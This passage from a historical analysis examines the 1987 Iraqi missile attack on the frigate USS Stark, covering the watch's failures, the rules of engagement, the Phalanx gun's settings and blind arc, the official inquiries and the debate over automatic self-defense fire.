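People who say that Stark's watch "hesitated" may mean that the officers did not recognize a threat, that they recognized it but delayed, or that they lacked the authority to act. The evidence is much the strongest for the first. The watch assumed the jet would fly past, nobody noticed for two minutes that it had turned toward the ship, and the bridge mistook the missile launch for a surface contact. Gajan, the executive officer, stood near Moncrief for about five minutes and, according to Sharp, did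 not feel that anything was wrong.

Even in the last minute or so, Moncrief and Gajan may not have grasped what was happening. A fire-control technician said something that the Navy has blacked out, Moncrief replied "Fine," and Gajan added, "Let him know who we are." That is a more natural thing to say about a careless pilot than about one who is attacking you.

Someone still has to decide when to put an automatic weapon in automatic mode, and an officer who sees no threat has little reason to do it. Automatic fire can make up for a slow decision in the last minute, but it can make up for a failure to recognize danger only if the navy routinely keeps the weapon in automatic mode.

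Moncrief also delayed asking the jet to identify itself. By 2103 he knew that it would pass within four miles and, if the Naval Institute's account is right, that its radar had locked on to his ship. He had ample reason to ask, but he waited five minutes. He expected a harmless answer, and perhaps he hoped that the pilot would turn away, as others had, before he needed to ask. He acted quickly once he saw the jet turn at 2107. Within about a minute, he called for the captain, ordered warnings and had the weapons console manned.

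Lack of authority is the weakest explanation for the delay. Brindel had certified Moncrief in writing, and the rules put the duty of self-defense ahead of everything else. Two of the rules that Sharp quoted are completely blacked out and could contain a restriction, but it would have to be consistent with his opinion that the rules were sufficient. Moncrief sent for the captain, perhaps because he wanted someone else to decide whether to fire. But he ordered the warnings without waiting for Brindel, and nothing in the rules required him to wait before making the ship ready.

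### The rules after the attack

The White House announced the next day that U.S. forces would fire on Iranian or Iraqi aircraft "flying in a pattern which indicates hostile intent" unless they gave adequate notice of their intentions (Reagan Library, *May 18, 1987*, 1987). Until then, American crews had been expected to ask pilots their intentions, but under the new policy pilots were expected to state them without being asked.

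In mid-June Weinberger gave Congress the definitions of hostile intent and a hostile act. Hostile intent was the threat of imminent use of force. An aircraft showed evidence of it by maneuvering to where it could fire a missile at a ship, and demonstrated it by locking a fire-control radar on to a ship. A hostile act was a launch or shot. Ships could defend themselves in either case, using only the force needed to deal with the threat, and anything beyond that required approval from Washington. Crews also had to go to general quarters whenever a contact approached in a threatening manner.

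By these definitions, the Iraqi jet gave evidence of hostile intent at about 2104, when it came within 38 miles, and it may have demonstrated hostile intent two minutes earlier with its radar. The pilot fired at 2107, so Moncrief would have had between three and five minutes in which he could lawfully shoot.

Read literally, though, the definitions are far too broad. Any Exocet-armed jet inside a circle 76 miles across around an American ship would count as a possible attacker. Commanders had never applied hostile intent that way. It gave them permission to shoot, but they still had to judge whether they should. The Naval Institute's 1989 article describes an American exercise off Libya in 1981, when Navy fighters met more than 100 Libyan fighters on the first day. By its account, all of the Libyans clearly showed hostile intent, and the Americans held their fire.

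The same article argues that no rule will ever mark the point at which force becomes automatic, except when the other side shoots first. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to make the decision, because they would have to define that point in advance. That is easier to do for a missile already in flight than for an aircraft that might launch one.

Accounts differ on whether the written rules changed. Sharp recorded that the Navy had issued modifications by the time he finished his report on 12 June. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, the rules officially stayed the same, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited the Gulf to urge commanders to interpret "hostile intent" more broadly. Sharp is a much better source, but both accounts could be right. The Joint Chiefs did not revise their general peacetime rules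 of June 1986 until October 1988, but the Gulf had its own supplement, which could have changed separately. The 1989 article describes the Gulf revision as mostly a change of emphasis that clarified commanders' authority and told them they did not have to wait to be shot at. The old rules had said much the same, so the larger change was probably in what commanders thought their superiors wanted.

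The Navy also tried to reduce ambiguous encounters. American and Iraqi officers worked out identification procedures, and in September 1987 the United States reissued its notices to pilots and mariners to include the new precautions. Few if any commercial airlines rerouted their flights.

By July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the Los Angeles Times (1988) described "hair-trigger rules of engagement" that let commanders shoot at anything that moved in a way that seemed to threaten American forces. The later standing rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff include both a right and an "obligation" to defend a unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes those rules as the baseline, which commanders adapt to the mission, the place and the threat.

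## The unused weapons, and whether an automatic Phalanx would have saved the ship

Once the Iraqi pilot had fired, Phalanx was probably the only weapon on Stark that could have shot down his missiles, as experts said at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. The argument for automatic ship defense therefore depends heavily on what the gun would have done if the crew had let it fire by itself. It might have stopped both missiles, but they came in along the edge of the area it could cover, and it had a fault that the crew knew about and had not fixed.

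### How Phalanx finds and shoots a missile

Phalanx is a six-barreled 20 mm gun mounted together with two radars, a computer and a drum of ammunition. General Dynamics developed it after 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles. Until then navies had designed their air defenses to shoot down piloted aircraft and had little that could hit a small missile flying low and fast.

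NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, lists the distance at which each step happens. The times below are for an Exocet, which covers about 10 nautical miles a minute.

1. The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, a minute before it would hit.
2. The computer tests the object's path. The object must be getting closer, its heading and speed must allow it to hit the ship, and its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. The computer drops anything that fails.
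3. At about five miles, or 30 seconds, the second radar locks on.
4. At about two miles, or 12 seconds, the gun opens fire at 3,000 rounds a minute. The second radar tracks both the missile and the stream of bullets, and the computer keeps moving the gun to close the gap between them.
5. The gun fires until the missile vanishes from the radar or changes speed and direction abruptly, as it would if it were breaking up. The gun then moves to the next target.

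The bullets are dense metal darts with no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the rush of air breaks it apart. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives a maximum effective range of only 1,625 yards, so the first rounds probably do more to correct the aim than to damage the missile. The original specification required the gun to keep missiles at least 230 yards from the ship, according to Naval Gazing. An Exocet flies from 1,625 yards to 230 yards in about four seconds, and the gun fires roughly 200 rounds in that time.

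The computer's tests do not check nationality. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal, but Phalanx does not use them. A friendly jet flying fast and low, straight at the ship, could pass every test.

### What each setting leaves to the operator

The Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes the manual and automatic modes. The figure for a gun starting from cold comes from a Navy spokesman quoted in reporter Mark Thompson's *Frigate's weapons turned off?* two days after the attack.

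| Setting | What the gun does | What a person must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Nothing | Power it up, which takes five to six minutes |
| Standby | Has power but cannot engage | Switch it to manual or automatic |
| Manual | Searches, tests and tracks, then shows "recommend fire" | Order it to fire |
| Automatic | Searches, tests, tracks and fires | Stop it if the target is wrong |

In both manual and automatic mode, the gun detects the missile and identifies it as a threat without help. The only difference is that in manual mode a person must give the order to fire. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual mode the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire. If the alarm came when the second radar locked on at five miles, the operator would have had about 18 seconds before the missile was close enough to shoot at. That is a short time, but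 he only had to recognize the alarm and give the order.

A gun in standby is much less ready to fire, because someone has to suspect an attack and take it out of standby first. That change is quick, and the spokesman said that a Phalanx with its power on could fire within five seconds.

### The state of the gun that night

Published accounts disagree about which setting Stark's Phalanx was in. Three days after the attack, Captain Brindel told reporters that it was normally in manual and that the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The Navy spokesman thought it was probably off. Covacevich Castex, a Chilean naval officer, wrote in *Ataque al USS "Stark"* that Lieutenant Moncrief had switched it to manual about a minute before the first hit. The U.S. Naval Institute described it as "turned off"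 in one passage and wrote in another that Moncrief had put it in standby at about 2108.

Sharp found that the Phalanx was in standby during the entire attack, and that neither Moncrief nor the senior technician switched it to manual. His finding deserves the most weight, since his team questioned the men involved under formal procedures. Brindel told reporters that he had been in the command center during the attack, but he was in his cabin and did not see what happened at the gun's controls. The Navy spokesman admitted that he did not know, and Covacevich Castex was working from press reports and official statements. Sharp named both men as having failed to select manual, which suggests that he had heard and rejected the story that one of them did.

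Naval Gazing follows the version in which the crew switched the gun to standby late, to warm it up. If so, the ship was even less ready than Sharp thought, because a gun that needs five minutes to power up would have been useless at 2108.

The accounts also disagree about whether the gun's radar was searching. The Naval Institute wrote that it began to search in standby, but that there was no sign it had detected the missiles. Early press reports accepted Brindel's statement that the gun was in manual and assumed that its radar must have been searching, so investigators were puzzled that no alarm had sounded. Sharp's finding largely explains why. If the radar did search in standby, it most likely missed the missiles because of the direction they came from. The gun could not have fired in standby, whether or not its radar was searching.

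### The captain's objection to automatic mode

Brindel said he avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at harmless aircraft flying low. In *Stark Tragedy*, a newspaper commentary, Army colonel Summers (1987) argued that Brindel would have been derelict if he had used automatic mode, because so many friendly aircraft flew in the area.

Industry sources disputed this, telling the Associated Press that in any mode the crew could program the gun to search only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. They had a point, since the Iraqi jet was closing at about 300 knots and an Exocet flies at about 600. A minimum speed of 450 knots would have excluded the jet and still allowed the gun to fire at the missile. But a fighter can easily fly faster than that, and the Navy's training text lists "high-speed, low-level aircraft" among the gun's intended targets. Brindel's worry was legitimate,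 and later shipboard accidents with Phalanx bore it out.

On 17 May, though, automatic mode would not have endangered the jet. The jet was still about 10 miles away when the first missile hit, roughly five times the range at which the gun opens fire.

In 1988 Brindel gave another reason for his general caution, which Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reprints. He said that in about 1985 an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, and that the Navy had drilled the episode into every commander in the Gulf. Navy officials could not immediately confirm his account. A story like that would make a captain reluctant to fire missiles at an unknown aircraft, but it is less relevant to a gun with a range of two miles.

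More importantly, Brindel's explanation does not account for the gun being in standby. Manual mode would have fully met his concern, because in manual the gun cannot fire until a person orders it to. In standby it could not fire either automatically or on a person's order, so Stark's watch had not chosen human control over automatic fire. The Navy spokesman said that ships at this level of alert did not usually have their weapons energized. If he was right, the fault lay partly in how the Navy ran its patrols. But his description is hard to reconcile with the official definition of that alert level, which required those on watch to be able to repel an urgent attack.

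### What automatic mode would have supplied

If Phalanx had been in automatic from the start of the watch, it would not have mattered that its operator was away from his post, that the lookout's shout never reached Moncrief, or that the two men at the radar-warning receiver saw no missile symbol. The gun would have used its own radar to detect and evaluate threats, and could have fired without an order. These are substantial advantages, because Moncrief could not order a defense against missiles that nobody had told him about.

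Manual mode with someone at the panel would have provided most of what automatic mode offered. The operator would have had to notice the alarm and give the order, but he would not have needed a warning from anyone else.

The crew's third choice was to use automatic mode only when an aircraft looked threatening. The Naval Institute argued that Moncrief should have switched the gun to automatic when the jet turned toward the ship at 2105. He did not see the turn until 2107, but the first missile was still about two minutes away, and switching from standby would have taken seconds. Stark would then have had an automatic Phalanx when it needed one, with almost no risk to friendly aircraft. But someone would have had to suspect an attack, and Moncrief seems to have expected the jet to fly past.

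### The blind arc

Automatic mode could not have widened the gun's field of fire. Stark had one Phalanx, near the stern on the roof of the helicopter hangar, with the rest of the superstructure in front of it. According to NavWeaps, the mount could turn about 150 degrees to either side. On a gun facing aft, that leaves a gap of about 60 degrees centered on the bow. Covacevich Castex describes the same gap, about 30 degrees on each side of the bow.

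Sharp put the missiles' approach at about 330 degrees relative, or 30 degrees to the left of the bow, which is almost exactly the edge of the gap. The figure is approximate, and an error of a few degrees would decide whether the gun could have fired at all. Covacevich Castex reported that the lookouts placed the missiles between 10 and 30 degrees off the bow, which would put them inside the gap, and he considered this the most probable reason the gun had not detected them. The Naval Institute said only that the missiles could have approached along the edge of the blind zone.

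The gun's position makes this slightly worse. The missiles hit near the bow, well forward of the hangar, so their bearing from the gun would have shifted a few degrees toward the bow in the last seconds of flight, when the gun had its best chance of hitting them.

Stark was steering 300 degrees and the missiles came from due west, so a turn of 30 degrees to the right would have put them 60 degrees off the bow, well within the gun's arc of fire. A frigate can usually make such a turn in less than a minute. Sharp noted that from 2058, when the jet first appeared on radar, until the second missile hit, the ship never maneuvered to "unmask batteries", the naval term for turning so that the ship's own structure does not block its weapons.

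Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, criticized the crew mainly for failing to turn the ship and for warning the jet too late. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* also mentions the failure to turn, and Covacevich Castex called the turn fundamental. The Naval Institute thought Phalanx might have countered both missiles, but only if the crew had set it to automatic and turned broadside to the attacker.

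The version of Phalanx on Stark took the ship's heading as an input but could not change it. Someone on the bridge would have had to order the turn, and would first have had to believe that an attack was possible. An automatic gun can make up for a watch that has missed the danger only when the missile comes from a direction the gun covers.

### A gun with a known fault

The gun might not have worked properly even with a clear view. It had intermittently failed one of its built-in checks, System Operability Test number five. Technicians later traced the failure to a wrongly connected wire in the elevation resolver, which measures the gun's vertical angle. The fault was still there when Stark sailed on 17 May.

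Brindel and the head of the ship's combat systems department knew about the failed tests but did not file a casualty report, the message a ship sends to report defective equipment. Brindel told Sharp's team that they hadn't filed one because his combat systems officer had said the gun worked in "Battle Short" mode, which keeps equipment running through faults that would normally shut it down, and because the suspect part was already on order. The actual fault was a misplaced wire, so a new part might not have fixed it.

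Unnamed Navy technicians told reporters within days of the attack that the ship had left port needing a Phalanx part it could not get. A Pentagon official said he had nothing to support this, and pointed out that Stark's readiness report on the day of the attack had mentioned no problem with the gun. Sharp's findings largely support the technicians' account. Sharp also found that the captain had decided the fault was not worth reporting, which explains why the readiness report did not mention it.

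It is hard to say how much the fault would have mattered. At 1,625 yards, an error of half a degree in elevation would send the bullets about 40 feet too high or too low, and an Exocet is only about 14 inches across. The gun tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim, so it could probably have compensated for a steady error, but an intermittent one would have been harder to correct in four seconds.

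The crew had not fired the Phalanx for training or calibrated it since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, and the calibration was overdue. They mistakenly believed they could fire it only in areas approved for gunnery. The Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action, and it may well have worked. But the crew had not checked recently, and they would not have found out by leaving it in automatic for eight weeks.

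### How well Phalanx stopped missiles

Phalanx did very well in early tests. In 1975 the Navy put a prototype on an old destroyer, the Alfred A. Cunningham, and fired several kinds of missiles at it. The gun destroyed all of them. In 1977 a pre-production gun on the destroyer Bigelow picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands while testers jammed its radar, and it exceeded the Navy's reliability requirement.

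After Argentine Exocets hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the U.S. Navy wanted to know how well the Phalanx gun would work against that kind of missile. In November 1983 it began a year of harder trials, with another old destroyer, the Stoddard, as the test ship and live warheads on some of the targets. NavWeaps reports that engineers used the lessons in an improved model, Block 1. But the Navy first installed Block 1 in 1988, so Stark had the older Block 0, whose shortcomings the trials had helped to identify.

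The Navy's trials against simulated Exocets three days before the attack were less encouraging than the early tests, but they covered a whole ship's defenses and do not give a success rate for Phalanx.

Phalanx was also less reliable in service than in trials. Navy records for 1997 to 1999, cited by NavWeaps, show that it was available between 72 and 81 percent of the time. Those figures are for a later model with later problems, but they give some idea of how often a ship's gun might not work.

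Stark also faced two missiles, about 25 seconds apart. The Block 0 drum held 989 rounds, enough for just under 20 seconds of continuous fire, and two sailors needed at least 10 minutes to reload it. If the gun had fired continuously at the first missile from two miles in, it would have used about 600 rounds, leaving less than eight seconds of fire for the second.

A successful shot might not have prevented all damage either. A missile that breaks up 13 feet above the water takes nearly a second to fall, and at an Exocet's speed the wreckage could travel about 300 yards before landing. The gun's specification allowed a kill as close as 230 yards, so wreckage could still have reached the ship. Most of the damage to Stark came from burning propellant, and the wreckage could also have started a fire, though probably a smaller one than an intact missile would.

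Suppose, for illustration, that a Phalanx in automatic mode had a 75 percent chance of working properly, a 50 percent chance of having the missiles inside its arc, and an 80 percent chance of stopping each missile it could engage. It would then have had a 24 percent chance of stopping both missiles and a 36 percent chance of stopping at least one. If the ship had turned to bring the missiles inside the arc, those chances would have doubled to 48 and 72 percent. Whatever the exact figures, any doubt about the arc reduces the value of automatic mode, and turning the ship removes that doubt.

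The House Armed Services Committee reached a similar view in June 1987, though without calculations. It concluded that no action by Stark could have ruled out a hit, but that the crew had failed to take steps that could have made one less likely. On this evidence, automatic mode alone would have given Stark a real chance of stopping the missiles, though probably not a good chance of stopping both.

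### Chaff

Chaff did not depend on the Phalanx gun's firing arc or wiring. A chaff cloud gives the missile's radar a second large echo beside the ship's, and with luck the missile follows the cloud while the ship moves away.

Stark's launchers were locked in a safe position, and the sailor who went out to arm them did not ask permission until about 2108. Sharp concluded that they were ready only seconds before the first missile hit. From then on, anyone at the controls in the combat information center could have fired them, but nobody did.

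The Naval Institute thought chaff could have worked even at that point, because the cloud forms within seconds. There may also have been time to decoy the second missile after the first hit, but it is unclear whether the launch controls still worked by then. Brindel said the first missile had knocked out the ship's electronics, although Sharp found that the ship never lost electrical power.

Covacevich Castex called it unacceptable that the chaff launchers were locked, and it is hard to disagree. Arming them endangers nobody outside the ship, and Coontz's crew had armed theirs as a precaution three days earlier. If Stark's crew had armed the launchers at 2103, when the petty officer first asked to warn the jet, they could have fired chaff as soon as the lookout reported a light on the horizon. The missile arrived more than two minutes after that report, and a single cloud might have drifted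 too far from the ship by then, so they would probably have needed to fire again.

A navy could automate chaff with far less worry about accidents than it has with guns. But on Stark, even an automatic launcher would have needed someone to arm it first and a sensor to recognize the missile.

### The weapons that could reach the aircraft

The Standard missile could have stopped the attack only by hitting the jet, preferably before the pilot fired at 2107. Until then, the crew would have been shooting at an aircraft that had not attacked anyone and came from a nearly friendly country. The Naval Institute suggested that if the watch had noticed the first launch, they might still have had time to fire at the jet before it turned away. Hitting the jet then would not have affected the Exocet already in the air. It could have prevented the second launch, but the pilot fired again only 70 seconds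 after the first. This crew seems unlikely to have recognized the launch, locked on and fired in time for a missile to fly the more than 15 miles to the jet.

NavWeaps claims that Stark could not have used the Standard missile because the jet was in the blind spot of one of its fire-control radars, the Separate Target Illumination Radar. The blind spot may have been real, but Sharp's findings do not support it as an explanation for the crew's inaction. He recorded that this radar was working and in standby, and that nobody tried to use it. A technician did lock the ship's second fire-control radar, the Combined Antenna System, on to the jet without any change of course.

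The 76 mm gun could fire at aircraft and had a better chance than the Standard missile of hitting a target close to the ship. But it was amidships, behind the mast and bridge, so using it also required the ship to turn. Stark's .50-caliber machine guns were not loaded, and the Naval Institute reported that the sailor assigned to one of them was lying down. This suggests the watch was relaxed, but a man with a machine gun had almost no chance of hitting an Exocet in the dark.

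The fire-control radars could have helped even if the ship never fired, since a lock-on would have warned the pilot if his jet carried a radar detector. Covacevich Castex adds that a fire-control radar already tracking the jet might have detected the missile as it separated. The technician did not lock on until the jet had fired both missiles. The Pentagon's account of its joint inquiry with Iraq, as summarized by the Los Angeles Times, puts the lock-on about five seconds before the first hit.

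An earlier lock-on would have carried some risk, because the pilot believed he was approaching an Iranian ship or one helping Iran. A sudden radar lock might have made him turn away, but it might also have made him fire sooner. It would have been safer to tell him by radio that the ship was American and lock on only if he kept coming, which is roughly the order the rules of engagement prescribed.

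## The investigations and the question of blame

By early June 1987, three official inquiries had looked into the attack. Rear Admiral Sharp investigated the ship for the Navy, Rear Admiral David Rogers went to Baghdad to learn what the Iraqi pilot had done, and staff of the House Armed Services Committee examined parts of both subjects. Sharp and the House committee faulted the crew for being unready and slow to respond. None of the investigators is publicly known to have recommended letting ships fire automatically, but the Navy still withholds most of Sharp's recommendations.

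### What each inquiry could see

General George Crist appointed Sharp on 19 May. Crist headed Central Command, the joint headquarters over American forces in the region, including the Middle East Force. Sharp reached Bahrain the next evening with six officers. He held formal hearings from 26 May to 5 June, first aboard La Salle and then the support ship Acadia, with Stark moored alongside. He named four officers as parties to the investigation, meaning that their conduct was in question: Captain Brindel, Lieutenant Commander Gajan, Lieutenant Moncrief and the ensign in charge of the watch in the combat information center. Navy laboratories and intelligence agencies helped him work out which equipment had been running that night and in what mode.

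The House staff came to Bahrain during the hearings and stayed about three days. According to the report that the U.S. Navy released, the four officers made no statements to the staff, on their lawyers' advice. The U.S. Naval Institute considered Sharp's investigation more authoritative because he cross-examined everyone involved, while the House staff interviewed only enlisted men. However, the Los Angeles Times wrote that Brindel told congressional investigators he had been in his quarters during the attack. That is hard to reconcile with Sharp's account or with the explanation Representative Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, gave when he published the findings on 13 June. He called them preliminary because the committee had not been able to talk to the ship's top officers, according to Stars and Stripes' *Robertson avoided combat, vets say* (1987), a news page that carried the story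 under an unrelated headline. The committee's 30-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) was therefore public four months before the Navy's.

Rogers, who worked on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, led a team of officers and diplomats with a narrower task. They were to establish how the pilot had carried out the attack and agree with Iraq on procedures to prevent another. They never interviewed the pilot, so they relied on what his superiors told them, and they did not assess Stark's crew or equipment. The Pentagon published a four-page summary on 3 June and kept the new procedures secret.

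According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon wrote in that summary that Stark had been patrolling with "all weapons systems operational". This could mislead readers about the ship's defenses, because Sharp's investigation found that its Phalanx had a known fault.

The Rogers team and the House committee also disagreed about whether the pilot was listening to the radio. His superiors told Rogers's team that he had been monitoring the international channels. The committee concluded that he had made no serious effort to listen to the emergency frequencies, and that Iraqi pilots did not monitor them systematically. Both warnings came too late for this to make much difference to the outcome, but it affects how much an earlier warning would have helped. If the committee was right, the pilot might also have missed a radio call at 2103, and the crew would have needed another way to get his attention.

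### What they found

The inquiries first corrected the government's account of the attack. On 19 May Defense Secretary Weinberger said that the ship had asked the plane its intentions, received no answer, and come under attack immediately afterward. According to news reports from 1987 and 1988 that Time later reprinted, reporters had learned by 7 June from American and Iraqi records that the warnings came after the launch. A congressman investigating the attack also said that Moncrief had twice dismissed a petty officer's suggestion that he warn the pilot. Sharp's released findings include only one such refusal, but the Navy has blacked out several of his findings for those minutes.

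Early press coverage had the Navy's investigators concentrating on why the ship failed to detect the missiles. By the time the Navy published a declassified version of Sharp's report on 15 October, the emphasis was on people. The federal appeals judge Higginbotham (1992), in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, a lawsuit over the attack, summarized the Navy's conclusions as four main causes:

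- the commander failed to recognize the threat from the jet
- the watch was improperly manned and carried out
- the weapons were not properly ready
- the commander failed to use radar to warn the pilot off

The October version was harsher in tone. Sharp described a "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities and a "cascade of failures". In passages the Naval Institute quoted the following spring, he wrote that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the watch team's readiness for air defense "had disintegrated".

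Yet Sharp praised the crew's preparation for fire and flooding. Each of the ship's three repair parties had 24 fully qualified men, though the manning document required only 18 or 19. The crew had completed 96 percent of its scheduled damage-control maintenance that quarter. Sharp recommended the Navy Cross for one of the dead, the Silver Star for another, and medals for dozens of survivors. The crew had also generally kept up with weapons maintenance, finishing all but three of the jobs scheduled for two recent weeks.

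Part of the difference may be that sailors can practice firefighting anywhere, while realistic air defense training needs an aircraft or a target drone to track. Sharp noted that the Middle East Force had no procedure for requesting either, because neither was available there. The lack of practice probably weakened the watch's skills, but it does not explain the empty consoles or the locked chaff launchers, since a crew can practice filling its stations and arming its launchers without a target.

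Aspin's committee spread the blame more widely. It found errors of omission by both the ship's crew and the pilot, and Aspin said that such an incident had been "bound to happen". American officials had assumed that Iraq would leave their ships alone, while Iraqi pilots took little care to identify their targets. This was the only published conclusion that extended the blame to the people who had sent the ship there. It also gives the crew's mistakes less weight, because a better watch might have saved Stark but would have left other ships exposed to pilots who fired at radar contacts.

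### From courts-martial to reprimands

On 19 June, the day that Crist endorsed Sharp's report, Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan lost their posts. Defense officials said privately that all three were certain to face courts-martial. But according to Stars and Stripes' *Kelso to decide Stark officers' fate* (1987), the Navy's investigators recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief and a lesser, non-judicial punishment for Gajan. The Navy tried to keep the recommendation secret to avoid prejudging the men or putting pressure on Admiral Frank Kelso, the commander of the Atlantic Fleet, who had to decide, but it leaked to the Washington Post. Kelso's superiors told him that no civilian official would intervene.

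Kelso decided on 27 July not to hold trials. He dealt with Brindel and Moncrief at an "admiral's mast", a disciplinary proceeding one step short of a court-martial. Neither man attended, but both accepted accountability in writing for the ship's lack of readiness and the inadequate measures taken to protect it. Black (1987) reported in *Stark's captain says probes should have checked others* that the charge was negligence in the performance of their duties. Each received a letter of reprimand, which an unnamed Navy officer told Black ends an officer's career.

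Brindel asked to retire. He had been promoted to captain only that January, and the law required three years at that rank to retire with it, so he left as a commander. His pension would be about $24,700 a year, compared with about $31,800 if he had served longer as a captain. Moncrief resigned after roughly eight years in the Navy, too few for any pension. Gajan received a letter of admonition from a different admiral and was removed from his post on Stark, but he could stay in the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*.

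Unusually, Kelso listed his reasons. The attack was unprovoked and came from a source that nobody expected to be hostile. Both men had shown great courage in saving the ship. Long trials would add to the grief of the families and the strain on the crew. He also thought a trial was unlikely to uncover new facts.

That last reason is persuasive for the combat information center, because Sharp had already questioned everyone who was in it, but less so for what Brindel's superiors had told him to expect and how they wanted him to behave. A defense lawyer at a court-martial would have had good reason to ask about that. By settling the matter administratively, the Navy avoided the only proceeding in which the officers could have made it address the question.

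### How far up the blame should go

The commander of the Atlantic Fleet decided Brindel's case. On the day of his punishment, Brindel told the San Diego Union that the investigation "didn't go high enough" and that the decision was "only a piece of the puzzle". He would say little more, except to complain about the engine trial his ship had been running on the evening of the attack. He said the Atlantic Fleet allowed its ships, including his, to do such training in the Gulf, while the Pacific Fleet did not. He conceded that the crew's attention had been "less than what you would want".

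The trial may explain why Brindel spent half an hour on the bridge, but it explains much less about the attack, because it had ended at least ten minutes before the pilot fired.

He was right about the scope of the investigation, though. Sharp reported to Crist, who was responsible for the whole region, so the command that Brindel wanted examined was the first to review the findings. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's top officer, wrote on 23 July that the report's focus was "correctly on STARK itself" and that others were separately examining the chain of command over the Middle East Force. Even that review, as he described it, concerned which command structure would work best, not whether Stark's superiors had done their jobs.

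Others had made a similar complaint. Within a week of the attack, Summers objected to "innuendo" against the captain and crew and blamed American policy. The Naval Institute's 1988 article asked whether the commander of the Middle East Force had set the tone by leaving his captains to choose between self-defense and overreaction, or whether the whole force had come to discount the danger. It concluded that peacetime habits were to blame, arguing that a navy used for delicate diplomacy cannot also keep its crews mentally ready for war.

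Some of Sharp's findings support the idea that the regional staff shared the crew's complacency. At about 2058 the staff radioed all its ships to ask who had data on "the current Iraqi ship attack profile", track 2202. The released findings contain no sign that the staff told Stark to challenge the jet or prepare its weapons, even after Stark's watch confirmed that it was following the track. The staff knew what kind of flight it was and apparently saw no need for an order.

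The same staff, however, had briefed the ship on indiscriminate attacks and repeated the warning the day before. A headquarters also has good reason not to direct a ship's self-defense by radio, since the captain is closer to the danger and has the authority to act. The regional command probably deserves some blame for allowing these flights to become routine and for sending ships where they could not train against aircraft, but it is harder to blame for the watch leaving two weapons stations empty.

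### What remains hidden

The Navy released a copy of Sharp's report in 2018 that left most of the findings of fact legible but blacked out most of the recommendations along with the opinions. The legible recommendations concern medals and a claim against Iraq for the deaths, the injuries and the cost of repairing the ship. Newspapers in October 1987 reported more of Sharp's opinion of the captain than the released copy shows.

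Iraq promptly apologized for the attack. It later paid $27,350,374 for the 37 deaths (Burns, 1990, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp*), and the American government passed the money on to the families.

Some of those families tried to find out more by suing General Dynamics and other contractors, alleging that Phalanx was defective and that the companies had concealed it. The Navy asked judges in Connecticut and Texas to dismiss the suits, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. Winter (1991) attached to his opinion in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* a declaration in which Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett listed what was classified. The list included the gun's reaction time, its probability of destroying a missile, test results that revealed its effectiveness, and reports of uncorrected faults. The rules of engagement were also classified.

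Appeals courts upheld the dismissal of both suits. In the Texas case, the families had gathered 2,500 pages of material, including statements from Brindel and two former General Dynamics employees. Higginbotham acknowledged that a jury might find problems in it, "or even wrongdoing", in how the company had built and tested the gun. He still upheld the dismissal because, without classified data, the families could not show how Phalanx should have performed that night. Government lawyers had shown the unabridged Navy report to the trial judge in private, but the families never saw it. Neither court ruled on whether the gun was sound. Anyone who argues that it would have saved the ship lacks the figures that would best settle the question.

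### Did anyone recommend automatic fire?

The published conclusions all point to better readiness. A properly manned and alert watch could have corrected each of the four causes Higginbotham listed. Aspin's committee said the ship should have sent a radio warning earlier and turned to bring its weapons and radars to bear. Rogers negotiated procedures with Iraq and had no mandate to consider the ship's weapons.

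Sharp faulted Moncrief and the senior technician for not putting Phalanx in manual, which suggests he did not believe the gun should have been in automatic.

The blacked-out recommendations leave some doubt. Crist wrote that he would carry out three of them soon and a fourth "periodically", as the commander of the Middle East Force saw fit. That sounds more like a drill or an inspection than a change in who controls a weapon. But Trost sent other recommendations to the Navy's engineering command, which handles ships' equipment, and one of those could have dealt with how crews set the gun. If so, it has stayed secret, so writers who later cited Stark in favor of automatic weapons could not have relied on it.

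The closest these early accounts come to recommending automatic self-defense is in the Naval Institute's, whose author thought Moncrief should have put Phalanx on automatic when the jet turned. The author also thought he should have changed course and locked a fire-control radar on to the jet. These were the author's own judgments, not an inquiry's findings.

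## How much time there is to decide, and what delay costs

None of the published inquiries into the attack on Stark called for automatic fire, but engineers who worked on the Navy's later ship defenses concluded from the time available that it was needed. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) considers a supersonic missile flying just above the sea. A ship's radar may not detect the missile until it comes over the horizon about 10 nautical miles away. At half a nautical mile a second, it hits the ship 20 seconds later. A manual decision typically takes 15 of those seconds. The missile is then 2.5 nautical miles away, and the ship's weapons have five seconds to aim, fire and reach it.

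Other Navy sources give similar figures. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) gives a ship less than 30 seconds between its first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimming missile and impact. For a missile flying half a mile a second, that implies a horizon of up to 15 miles. A training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, also covers slower missiles and puts the time from detection to engagement at less than a minute.

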